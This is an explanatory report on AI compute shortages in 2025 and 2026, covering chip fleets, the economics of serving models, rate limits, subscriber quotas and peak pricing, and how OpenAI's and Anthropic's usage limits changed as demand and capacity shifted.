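# Compute bottlenecks in AI: usage limits, cluster size and the speed of research

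## What does it mean for an AI company to run short of compute?

Compute is the computing capacity available for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the chips a company can use and the operations those chips can perform in a given time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use it to answer customers' requests, test research ideas and train new models. In 2025 and 2026, demand for compute exceeded supply. Providers capped how much customers could use their models, and the providers' own researchers competed with customers for the same machines.

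### Chips, tokens and training runs

AI chips are processors that do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon has a line called Trainium. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. Engineers count the calculations in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Because most fleets mix kinds and generations of chip, analysts often express a fleet's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same peak speed.

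Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers who build on a model pay by the token. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists the GPT-5.6 Luna model at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, and GPT-5.6 Terra at ten times those prices.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing a model. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or pieces of code, and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, whether for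 customers or for the company's own staff.

The final training run produces the released version of a model. Before committing to one, researchers run experiments, which are usually much smaller runs that test a change to the model's design, data or training method. Many of these experiments yield nothing useful, but all of them use chip time.

### One stock of chips, several uses

When an AI company uses a chip to answer customers, it cannot use that chip for an experiment at the same time. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the IPO prospectus the company filed in October 2026. Anthropic rents Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs from several suppliers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that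 the company has also spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips.

SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, told investors in its prospectus that it could use its chips for its own AI, such as the Grok 5 model then in training at its Colossus II data centre, or let other companies use some of them (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for such access through May 2029, which SpaceX judged to be worth more than what xAI might have learned by using the chips itself. The deal covers the whole of the older Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of Colossus II, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dividing the fee by the older site's chips alone gives about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, so the true price is somewhat lower because the fee also covers part of Colossus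 II.

Chips that suit one use do not always suit another. A large training run needs thousands of chips close together and in constant communication, while answering a customer's question takes only a few, which can be almost anywhere. OpenAI trains its most advanced models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Some of the cheaper machines would be of little use for a frontier training run, so taking them away from customers would not speed one up by much. The premium machines can do either job, so training and customer service compete directly for them.

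### Shortage and scarcity

All compute is scarce in the economist's sense, because using it for one thing means not using it for another, and this would be true even for a company with ten times as many chips as OpenAI. A company has a shortage, which is a narrower condition, when customers would buy more at the posted price than it can serve. In a textbook market, the price would then rise until the excess demand disappeared. A provider that holds its price steady has to limit demand in some other way.

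Anthropic claims a shortage in this sense. Tom's Hardware reports that the company told investors it had consistently worked under conditions in which "customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic has an incentive to overstate the shortage, because excess demand makes its shares more attractive to potential buyers. But misleading statements in a prospectus carry legal liability, and Anthropic's purchases fit the claim. When demand exceeds its contracted capacity, it buys compute on short terms, typically at a higher cost per unit.

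OpenAI's position is less clear. Friar called compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and argued that with more of it OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster between 2023 and 2025. Her evidence is that revenue and compute each grew roughly tenfold over those two years. But revenue also pays for compute, so the two would have risen together even if OpenAI had never turned a customer away. She adds that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it, which suggests that the shortage comes and goes. It may also affect only some models. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which would make little sense if demand for that model already exceeded what the company could serve.

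Even a real shortage is partly a choice. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. It could have served more of them by taking chips away from research, but it evidently thought the research was worth more than the lost sales.

The word "shortage" fits the researchers less well, because they do not buy chip time at a posted price and a good team can nearly always think of another experiment. The relevant measure for them is the value of the experiments they have to drop or postpone, which is much harder to observe than a queue of paying customers. This is one reason people disagree about how much a lack of compute slows research.

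### How much compute is there?

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. Friar gives 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. The 2025 figure is enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Power is an imperfect guide to computing speed, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore converted the gigawatts into H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's main chips and servers and assumptions about which chip generations OpenAI was using each year.

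| End of year | Power (OpenAI) | H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | about 1.1 kW |

The last column comes from division and is approximate because OpenAI rounded its figures. It accounts for the difference between the two growth rates. Power tripled each year, while computing capacity roughly quadrupled, rising about 17-fold in two years.

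The 1.7 million figure is an estimate, and Epoch AI puts its 90% confidence interval at 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI got a broadly similar number from a separate calculation, based on plausible rental prices and press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The 1.7 million probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them might add about a quarter to the total, and at most a half. The total is also in H100-equivalents, which measure peak speed, and real jobs never reach that speed.

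### Why a fleet that quadruples every year can still be too small

A company can quadruple its chips in a year and still be short of compute if demand grows faster, as it did for Anthropic. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of the first half of 2025, while its spending on compute rose a little less than fourfold.

The gap between 14 and 4 overstates the shortfall. Revenue is a loose measure of how much computing customers want, since a company can earn more from the same chips by charging more for their output or running its models more efficiently. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But some of that rise resulted from tight supply, because demand surged while the number of chips was fixed, so each chip had more paid work to do.

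The fleet was fixed because companies have to order capacity long before they use it. Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead. OpenAI says it must plan infrastructure years ahead, while demand changes much faster. The chips that served customers in early 2026 were therefore ordered in 2024 or 2025, when hardly anyone would have predicted the growth that followed. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI. By comparison, a fleet that quadruples in a year grows by about 41% in a quarter.

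That pace of growth did not last. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That 47% increase is not far above the 41%. If both rates held, the shortage would stop getting much worse, though the backlog would remain.

Each answer can also take more compute than it used to, so a company's load can rise even if it gains no customers. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they reply, and Bengio and colleagues note that this uses more compute both in training and each time someone asks the model a question.

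Researchers can also run short of compute even as a company adds chips, because training runs grow too. The compute used in the largest runs has grown four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI, although data on the leading companies' models are limited after early 2025. If a company quadruples its computing capacity and its next big run uses four times as much compute as the last, the run takes up the same share of capacity as before, and the share left for other work doesn't grow.

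Chip rental prices offer a way to check these claims without relying on the companies' own statements. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year. The rent on an ageing chip should normally fall as better ones arrive, so the rise means that buyers were bidding against each other for a limited supply. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

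### From chips to training runs

One way to gauge what a fleet of this size can do is to calculate how long a million H100s would need to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has never published how much compute the training used, but a common outside estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The peak speed of one H100, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so they achieve only part of this. The share they achieve is called utilisation, and 35% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. The sum is then:

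- speed of the fleet: 1,000,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second
- time needed: 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.5 × 10²⁰ ≈ 58,000 seconds, or about 16 hours

On the same assumptions, OpenAI's whole fleet would have taken six and a half days at the end of 2023 and a little over nine hours at the end of 2025.

Nobody would do it this way, because the chips sit in many different buildings and a single job spread over all of them would run at far lower utilisation. If each run more realistically used about 22,000 chips for a month, a million H100s could support 45 runs at once. This agrees with Epoch AI's statement that a company with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized trainings simultaneously.

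GPT-4 is an old model, and if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they become a hundred times bigger in little more than three years. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's, at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would occupy all million chips for 67 days, during which the company could not use them to serve customers or test ideas.

Anthropic warned investors that if it cannot get enough compute, or uses what it has badly, it may be unable to serve its customers adequately or train models that stay competitive, according to Financial Express's summary of the prospectus. When compute runs short, customers face usage caps, slower replies or higher bills. Research also slows, because experiments wait for chips or never run.

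## How do providers ration access when demand exceeds capacity?

A provider can nearly always serve one more user by making the others wait a little longer. Many usage limits exist to keep the load below the point where these delays become intolerable. That point depends on how a chip serves a model.

### Serving many users with one chip

A model handles each request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) from memory, and does fairly little arithmetic with them. Decode speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory, according to *A Controlled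 Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026).

The chip also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far, because recomputing them each time would be very slow. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with eight billion weights, each token takes up 128 KiB of cache, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) takes up 512 MiB. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and this model's weights fill 16 of them, which leaves room for at most about 120 such conversations, or three if the prompts are 128,000 tokens long. When the memory fills up, the serving software interrupts some requests and has to recompute or reload their caches before they can resume, as *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes.

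Serving one user at a time would waste most of the chip's computing capacity. An H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read those 16 gigabytes of weights, whether it computes one token or a hundred. Serving software therefore groups requests into a batch and produces the next token for all of them in a single pass. Total output rises with batch size until the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit, according to *GAUSS* (2026).

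The table gives rough figures for Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 when every conversation is 4,096 tokens long. They include only the time the chip spends reading memory, at 3.35 terabytes per second, so real speeds would be lower.

| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 ms | 203 | 203 |
| 10 | 6.4 ms | 157 | 1,570 |
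| 100 | 20.8 ms | 48 | 4,800 |

A hundred users together get about 24 times as much output as one user alone, but each gets less than a quarter of the speed. The caches cause the slowdown, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch but has to read each conversation's cache separately. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the same trade-off as a curve of cost per token against speed per user. A provider can choose what speed to sell, but faster tokens cost more.

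New requests can also slow answers already in progress. All the requests in a batch share one pass, so a single long prompt delays everyone's next token. Serving software can reduce this delay by splitting long prompts into chunks or by running prefill and decode on separate chips. It can also make new requests wait. *Mind the Delay* (2026) explains that this keeps existing answers flowing but delays the first word for new users.

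### Why providers need spare capacity

Once the batches are full, new requests have to queue. In the simplest model of a queue, customers arrive at random and a single server handles them in turn, taking a random amount of time for each. If the server is busy a fraction u of the time, the mean wait before service begins is u/(1−u) times the average service time, because a new customer finds an average of u/(1−u) customers ahead and waits an average of one service time for each.

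At 50% load, the average wait equals the time it takes to serve one request. The wait is 4 times the service time at 80% load and 19 times at 95%. If a request takes ten seconds to serve, going from 80% to 95% load lengthens the average wait from 40 seconds to more than three minutes. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

Large providers do much better than this because a request can go to whichever machine is free. When a hundred servers share one queue, the mean wait at 95% load is only about a tenth of a service time. Sharing smooths out chance variation, but it doesn't help when everyone's demand rises together, as on a weekday morning or after a popular release. If requests exceed capacity by 5% for an hour, the backlog grows to three minutes of work for the entire fleet, however many machines it has. Software that gets no answer also tends to try again, which adds to the load. OpenAI's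 *Rate limits* advises developers to lengthen the delay after each failed attempt and add a random amount, so that their programs don't all retry at once.

### Limits by the minute

Developers' software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Providers put rate limits on these requests, which cap usage over a short period. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three for each model. Each minute, a Claude Opus 5.5 customer on the lowest standard tier may send up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. Customers on the highest standard tier get five times as many tokens. The separate caps on input and output match the two phases of serving, since processing input puts most of its load on the chip's arithmetic units and generating output puts most on its memory. On the lowest tier, the token limits for Claude Fable 5.2 are a quarter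 of those for Opus 5.5, which suggests that Fable takes more compute to serve.

Anthropic enforces the limits with a method called a token bucket. A bucket might, for example, hold 2 million tokens and refill steadily at 2 million a minute, or about 33,000 a second. Each request removes as many tokens as it contains. If a customer with a full bucket sends a burst of requests containing 1.5 million tokens, half a million remain. Ten seconds later the bucket has refilled to about 833,000. If the customer then sends requests containing another 1.2 million tokens, Anthropic accepts about 833,000 tokens' worth and refuses the rest, which the customer can send successfully after another 11 seconds.

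A cap that reset every minute would let the same customer send 2 million tokens in the last second of one minute and 2 million more in the first second of the next. The bucket allows little more than half that total in the same two seconds.

A provider may also restrict how fast a customer's traffic grows, even when it is within the other limits. OpenAI tells customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so reaching ten million takes about an hour and a half. This gives the provider some time to assign more chips to the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, limits how many requests a customer can have in progress at once. The limit is 500 for its larger V4-Pro model and 2,500 for the smaller V4-Flash, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Of all these limits, this is the closest to a limit on memory, because every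 request in progress keeps a cache in memory.

Rate limits alone do not show that a provider is short of capacity. OpenAI says it uses them to prevent abuse, to stop one customer from slowing the service for everyone else, and to manage the total load. The first two reasons would apply even to a company with chips to spare. Requests within the limits can still fail. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and OpenAI has separate error codes for customers who send too much too quickly and for overloaded models.

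### Limits on subscribers

Usage limits for people who pay a flat monthly fee cover longer periods. Anthropic gives paying subscribers one allowance that resets five hours after their first message and another that resets weekly. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the Max plan costs $100 a month, provides five times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan under both allowances, and has a separate weekly limit for Fable. Long conversations and higher effort settings use up the allowances faster, so neither is a fixed number of messages.

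The five-hour limit stops a subscriber from using a whole week's allowance in one afternoon, and the weekly cap restricts the total. A week contains nearly 34 five-hour windows, and few people who type their own requests use up more than one or two of them a day. A hypothetical weekly cap worth fifteen full windows would leave most subscribers unaffected and mainly restrict those who keep software running day and night.

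A subscriber who reaches a cap may be able to switch to a smaller model. This saves compute because the chip has fewer weights to read for each token and, usually, smaller caches to store. In March 2026, PYMNTS, a payments news site, listed such downgrades among the controls AI providers were tightening. Users who reach the caps on Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, can wait or switch to another model, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

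All these measures limit how much each customer uses, so if the number of customers grows fast enough, the provider still has to cut everyone's allowance or stop accepting new customers. Closing sign-ups protects existing customers but shuts out new ones, which slows the provider's growth. A provider can also close just one product to new customers. Anthropic, for example, no longer sells guaranteed monthly capacity but still honours existing commitments, according to its *Service tiers*. A milder measure is to start new customers on low limits. Anthropic does this too, although it cites fraud rather than capacity as the reason.

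### Priority for those in a hurry

When load is high, a provider can serve some requests before others. Mistral's *Priority Tier* describes a separate queue that the company serves before its standard traffic. This adds no capacity, so the time that priority customers save is added to other customers' waits. In the simple queue at 80% load, giving priority to one request in five would cut the mean wait for those requests from 4 service times to just under 1. The mean wait for the rest would rise to about 4.8, and the overall mean would stay at 4.

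Providers sell speed as well as priority. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers answers at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for twice the price per token. One way to reach such speeds is to run smaller batches, which lowers the chip's total output and makes a surcharge reasonable. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may serve some requests at standard speed and charge the standard rate for them.

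### Moving work to quieter hours

A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them are underused the rest of the time. Suppose customers keep 90,000 chips busy for eight hours a day and 40,000 for the other sixteen. The average is under 57,000, but the provider still needs 90,000, plus some headroom. If it persuades customers to move a fifth of their daytime work to the night, the daytime load falls to 72,000 chips and the night load rises to 49,000. The provider can then take on up to a quarter more customers with the same habits without buying more chips.

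The gain is smaller for a company that already gives its idle chips to researchers at night, because work that customers move to the night displaces experiments. It is also smaller where customers live in many time zones, because their peaks partly cancel out. Anthropic still had busy hours when it doubled the five-hour allowance outside them for two weeks. Its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) defined them as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern Time on weekdays, when the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon.

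DeepSeek uses prices for the same purpose. It charges twice as much per token during seven hours of each weekday, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. These hours correspond to the Chinese working day with a break for lunch. Chen reported in *AI by night* that the company had earlier offered night-time discounts of up to 75% when daytime demand strained its servers.

Batch services go further by letting the provider choose when to do the work. A customer who submits a file of requests through OpenAI's *Batch API* pays half price and gets the results within 24 hours. If OpenAI has not finished by then, it cancels the remaining requests and charges only for the completed ones, so it never has to add capacity for this traffic. OpenAI also sells a service called Flex at batch prices, with slower answers and a model that is sometimes unavailable. Providers can run work that can wait on the capacity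 they keep in reserve for urgent requests, and postpone it when those requests arrive. The chips can then run close to full load without long waits for urgent requests.

### Why agents load the system more than chat

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. After each step, the model receives another request containing the instructions, the history so far and the newest result. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives the example of a task that takes 30 such requests.

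Token use adds up quickly when an agent resends its history with each request. If the agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000, the last of 30 requests contains 68,000 tokens and the 30 requests total 1.17 million. A chat user who asks one question might send a few hundred tokens.

Caching avoids most of the repeated work. If the provider keeps the key-value cache between steps, the chip processes only the new tokens, which come to 68,000 over the whole task. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4-Pro, the input would cost about 77 cents without caching and about 7 cents with it. Providers have adapted their limits to this. Anthropic leaves cached tokens out of its cap on input for most purposes, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache.

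But cached tokens still use resources. The provider has to store the cache while the agent waits for a tool to finish, and the chip has to read it again for every token the model writes. Even in the small Llama model, the cache for a 68,000-token conversation takes up about 9 gigabytes, so an H100 could hold only seven such caches. If the provider discards a cache to make room for others, it has to process the whole history again at the next step. New tokens can also take a lot of computation. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) reports that one long addition to the history is enough to saturate a chip.

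Agents also work without the pauses of a human conversation. A chatbot user spends a minute reading an answer, during which the chip can serve others. An agent sends its next request as soon as its tool has finished. One person can run several agents at once and leave them working overnight. But much of this work is easy to postpone. An agent can usually review a large body of code at three in the morning, so heavy users of agents can respond to off-peak prices more easily than other customers.

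### Quotas and prices

A quota and a higher price can cut total use by the same amount, but they cut different uses. A higher price deters people for whom the extra work is worth little, along with people who value it but can't afford it. A quota stops whoever has used the most, however valuable their next request would be. A higher price also brings in money that can pay for more chips, while the provider earns nothing from the time customers spend waiting when they reach a quota.

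Under a flat subscription, an additional request costs the subscriber nothing, so the price doesn't restrain use after signup, but the provider still has to find compute for each request. This mattered little when subscribers typed their own questions, because typing limited how many they could send. With agents, two people who pay the same $100 can differ enormously in what they cost to serve. Raising everyone's fee would drive away light users, who are the profitable ones, while heavy users would stay. A quota is the obvious remedy for a provider that wants to keep the fee flat, but it has to be enforceable. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic blocked outside tools that had posed as its official software to get around the limits on flat-rate plans.

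Many providers now combine the two. Anthropic lets subscribers who reach their limit buy usage credits to continue. According to The Decoder, OpenAI moved business customers of Codex, its coding agent, from a charge per message to a charge per token. The Decoder also suggests that providers don't raise prices enough to eliminate the excess demand because they are competing fiercely for users and fear losing them.

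In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of a million tokens of V4-Pro output from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. The company had earlier described the aim of peak pricing as "better distribution of resources", according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026). That aim explains why the peak price is higher, but not why the off-peak price is more than double the old one. Some Chinese developers objected that prices that vary by the hour make their costs hard to plan.

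Anthropic's subscribers find it hard to tell when a quota has become tighter, because the allowance is not a fixed number of messages and the company reserves the right to adjust it "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". Even if they notice, they can't tell from the cap alone whether the company is short of chips or wants to sell them more credits.

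## How did usage limits change in 2025 and 2026, and was a lack of compute the cause?

The timing of changes to usage limits is better evidence of their cause than the limits themselves. If a lack of compute caused the changes, limits should tighten when demand jumps and loosen when new chips arrive. Many of the changes since March 2025 fit that pattern, but several do not.

### 2025: viral images and round-the-clock coding

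On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users flooded it with requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary rate limits while the company made the feature more efficient. He did not say how strict the limits were (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*). Free users would soon get up to three images a day, according to TechSpot (2025). On 31 March Altman said that ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour, compared with five days for its first million after launch.

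A day later Altman warned users to "expect new releases from openai to be delayed", along with breakages and slow service (post reproduced in NE Herald, 2025). A surge of customers could therefore delay new products as well as slow existing ones. He blamed "capacity challenges" in general, so a shortage of engineers' time may have contributed to the delays as much as a shortage of chips.

Anthropic's trouble that summer built up more slowly. Claude Code, its coding agent, can work for hours without supervision. In July 2025 many developers on the $200 Max plan were locked out after a few requests, with no explanation, according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025). On 28 July Anthropic announced weekly limits starting in late August, which it estimated would affect less than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic said in the announcement, quoted by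 Willison (2025), that some customers were running Claude Code day and night and that one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

In an email to subscribers, Anthropic said that such use was "impacting system capacity for all". It also complained to VentureBeat about people who shared accounts or resold access. Most customers on the $200 plan could still expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4. Since a week has 168 hours, the Sonnet allowance was enough to run one copy nonstop, and often two. Few people would reach the limits unless they ran several copies at once or relied heavily on Opus.

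### The crunch of spring 2026

Traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Traffic grew 2.5-fold in under six months, while a fleet that quadruples every year would at most have doubled. The article attributes the growth in demand to agents. Anthropic also gained many users from ChatGPT after the Pentagon blacklisted Claude, according to PCWorld's *Claude’s sudden surge in users is slowing it down for everyone* (2026).

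From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic encouraged off-peak use by doubling the five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours, without counting the extra usage towards any weekly limit. On 26 March, it also made the five-hour allowance run out faster for free, Pro and Max users between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific Time on weekdays, but left their weekly limits unchanged. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said in a post on X that this was "to manage growing demand for Claude". Anthropic made no formal announcement, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*.

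Shihipar expected the change to affect about 7% of users and advised them to move heavy background jobs to other hours, according to The Deep View. Anthropic did not publish how fast the allowance would now drain. Some of the complaints that followed probably had a different cause. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Shihipar attributed some of the unusually fast drain to users resuming long conversations when Anthropic no longer held the cache.

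The service also kept failing. The Claude API was down for nearly 23 hours in the 90 days to 8 April, an uptime of 98.95%. Software companies typically promise 99.99%, which would allow about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, told the Journal that he considered Anthropic's Opus 4.6 the best model for businesses but had switched to OpenAI's because Anthropic "has just been going down all the time". Outages can be caused by overloaded machines or faulty software, and the uptime figure does not show how much downtime was due to each.

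OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products that would run on a new model. The app went offline on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the end of the Sora API for September, according to The Decoder. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that OpenAI was making "very tough trades" over what it could not pursue for lack of compute. The closure is better evidence of a compute shortage than a usage cap is, because a company earns nothing from a product it has closed. But compute was only part of the reason, and OpenAI would presumably have kept the app running if it had made enough money.

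Makers of other coding tools tightened their limits in the same weeks. The code editor Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas in March. GitHub announced new limits for Copilot on 10 April, citing rapid growth, intensive use and "high concurrency" (many requests at once).

Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* advertised a new $100 plan for heavy users, with double the normal Codex usage until 31 May. OpenAI was clearly short of compute, but it rationed some products, and even closed one, while promoting others. It was moving its chips to where it expected them to earn the most.

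### Anthropic rents Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, the older of the two SpaceX data centres covered by the $1.25 billion-a-month deal. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the site's size as more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, about a sixth of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that many of the chips are faster than an H100.

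The main attraction of Colossus 1 was that Anthropic could use it soon. Anthropic already had much larger deals, including one with Amazon for up to 5 GW and another with Google and Broadcom for 5 GW. But less than 1 GW of the Amazon capacity would arrive by the end of 2026, and the Google capacity would not begin to arrive until 2027. Colossus 1 already existed, and Anthropic expected to have all of it within the month.

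Anthropic announced higher limits in the same statement, effective that day. It doubled the five-hour allowance on Claude Code for all paid plans except usage-based Enterprise contracts. It also stopped reducing Claude Code limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and considerably raised the API rate limits for its Opus models. It said the new chips would "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers".

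Anthropic's withdrawal of the peak-hour reduction is the best single piece of evidence that a lack of compute caused the spring limits. The company had introduced the reduction to cope with demand and dropped it less than two months later, after securing more chips, even though demand was still growing. It could have given all the new chips to its researchers and left the limits in place.

Anthropic chose the date and wrote the explanation, which weakens the evidence. A company loosening its limits for another reason, such as OpenAI's offer on Codex, would also have been glad to announce it alongside a large compute deal. The limits also rose immediately, although the chips were due to arrive over the following weeks. Perhaps part of Colossus 1 was already running Claude. Or Anthropic may have used its reserves or research capacity because it knew more chips were coming. In that case, the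 limits depended on expected supply as well as on the chips it already had.

The episode also doesn't show how severe the shortage was. Anthropic publishes neither the size of its allowances in tokens nor the number of people who reach them, so an outsider can't work out how much extra usage the 300 megawatts made possible. Total usage probably rose by much less than double, because a larger five-hour allowance lets people work in longer bursts, but those who were already using up their weekly allowance could do no more work in total until Anthropic raised that too. Anthropic did so on 13 May (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026) and later announced a smaller but permanent increase (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026).

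| Start (2026) | Five-hour allowance on Claude Code | Weekly allowance on Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Double outside weekday peak hours, until 28 March | No change |
| 26 March | Runs out faster in weekday peak hours | No change |
| May, with the Colossus 1 deal | Double; no peak-hour reduction | No change |
| 13 May | No change | 50% higher, until 19 July |
| 14 September | No change | 25% higher, permanently |

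Anthropic's first three changes all concerned short-term use, which is what one would expect from a company whose main problem was its busiest hours.

### Fable 5 and the five-hour cap

Anthropic's most capable public model in July 2026 was Fable 5. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, but Anthropic planned to remove it from subscriptions on 7 July and sell it only by the token. It postponed the date to 12 July and then to 19 July, according to Noqta (2026). The developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote on 12 July that compute constraints were the original reason for the plan (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had wanted to know more about demand and its own capacity before committing itself.

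Anthropic eventually compromised by letting Max and Team Premium subscribers keep Fable 5 from 20 July, still for up to half of their weekly allowance. Pro subscribers and ordinary Team members had to buy usage credits to use it, but received a one-time credit of $100. At Noqta's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, that would buy two million output tokens, ignoring the cost of input. Anthropic later applied the same split between plans to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

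The 50% bonus on Claude Code's weekly limits ended at the same time, which cut them by a third. Max subscribers could use half of their Claude Code limit on Fable, so their Fable allowance fell from 75% of the standard limit to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that Anthropic admitted demand for Fable had been hard to manage and said it was still investing in capacity.

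OpenAI, by contrast, was loosening its limits. On 12 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and ChatGPT, announced that the company was "temporarily removing the 5 hour usage limit restriction" for Plus, Business and Pro plans, in a post quoted in eesel AI's *OpenAI removed Codex's 5-hour limit* (2026). A reply in *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, confirms the date. OpenAI had also made its GPT-5.6 Sol model more efficient, so each task used less of the allowance. Efficiency gains like this can relieve a compute shortage without new chips.

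OpenAI restored the five-hour cap for Plus subscribers on 25 August, after six weeks without it. Mendes, in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*, quotes Sottiaux's two reasons. The cap would "smoothen the load on our compute", letting OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous. It would also protect casual users, who had been accidentally using up their whole week's allowance.

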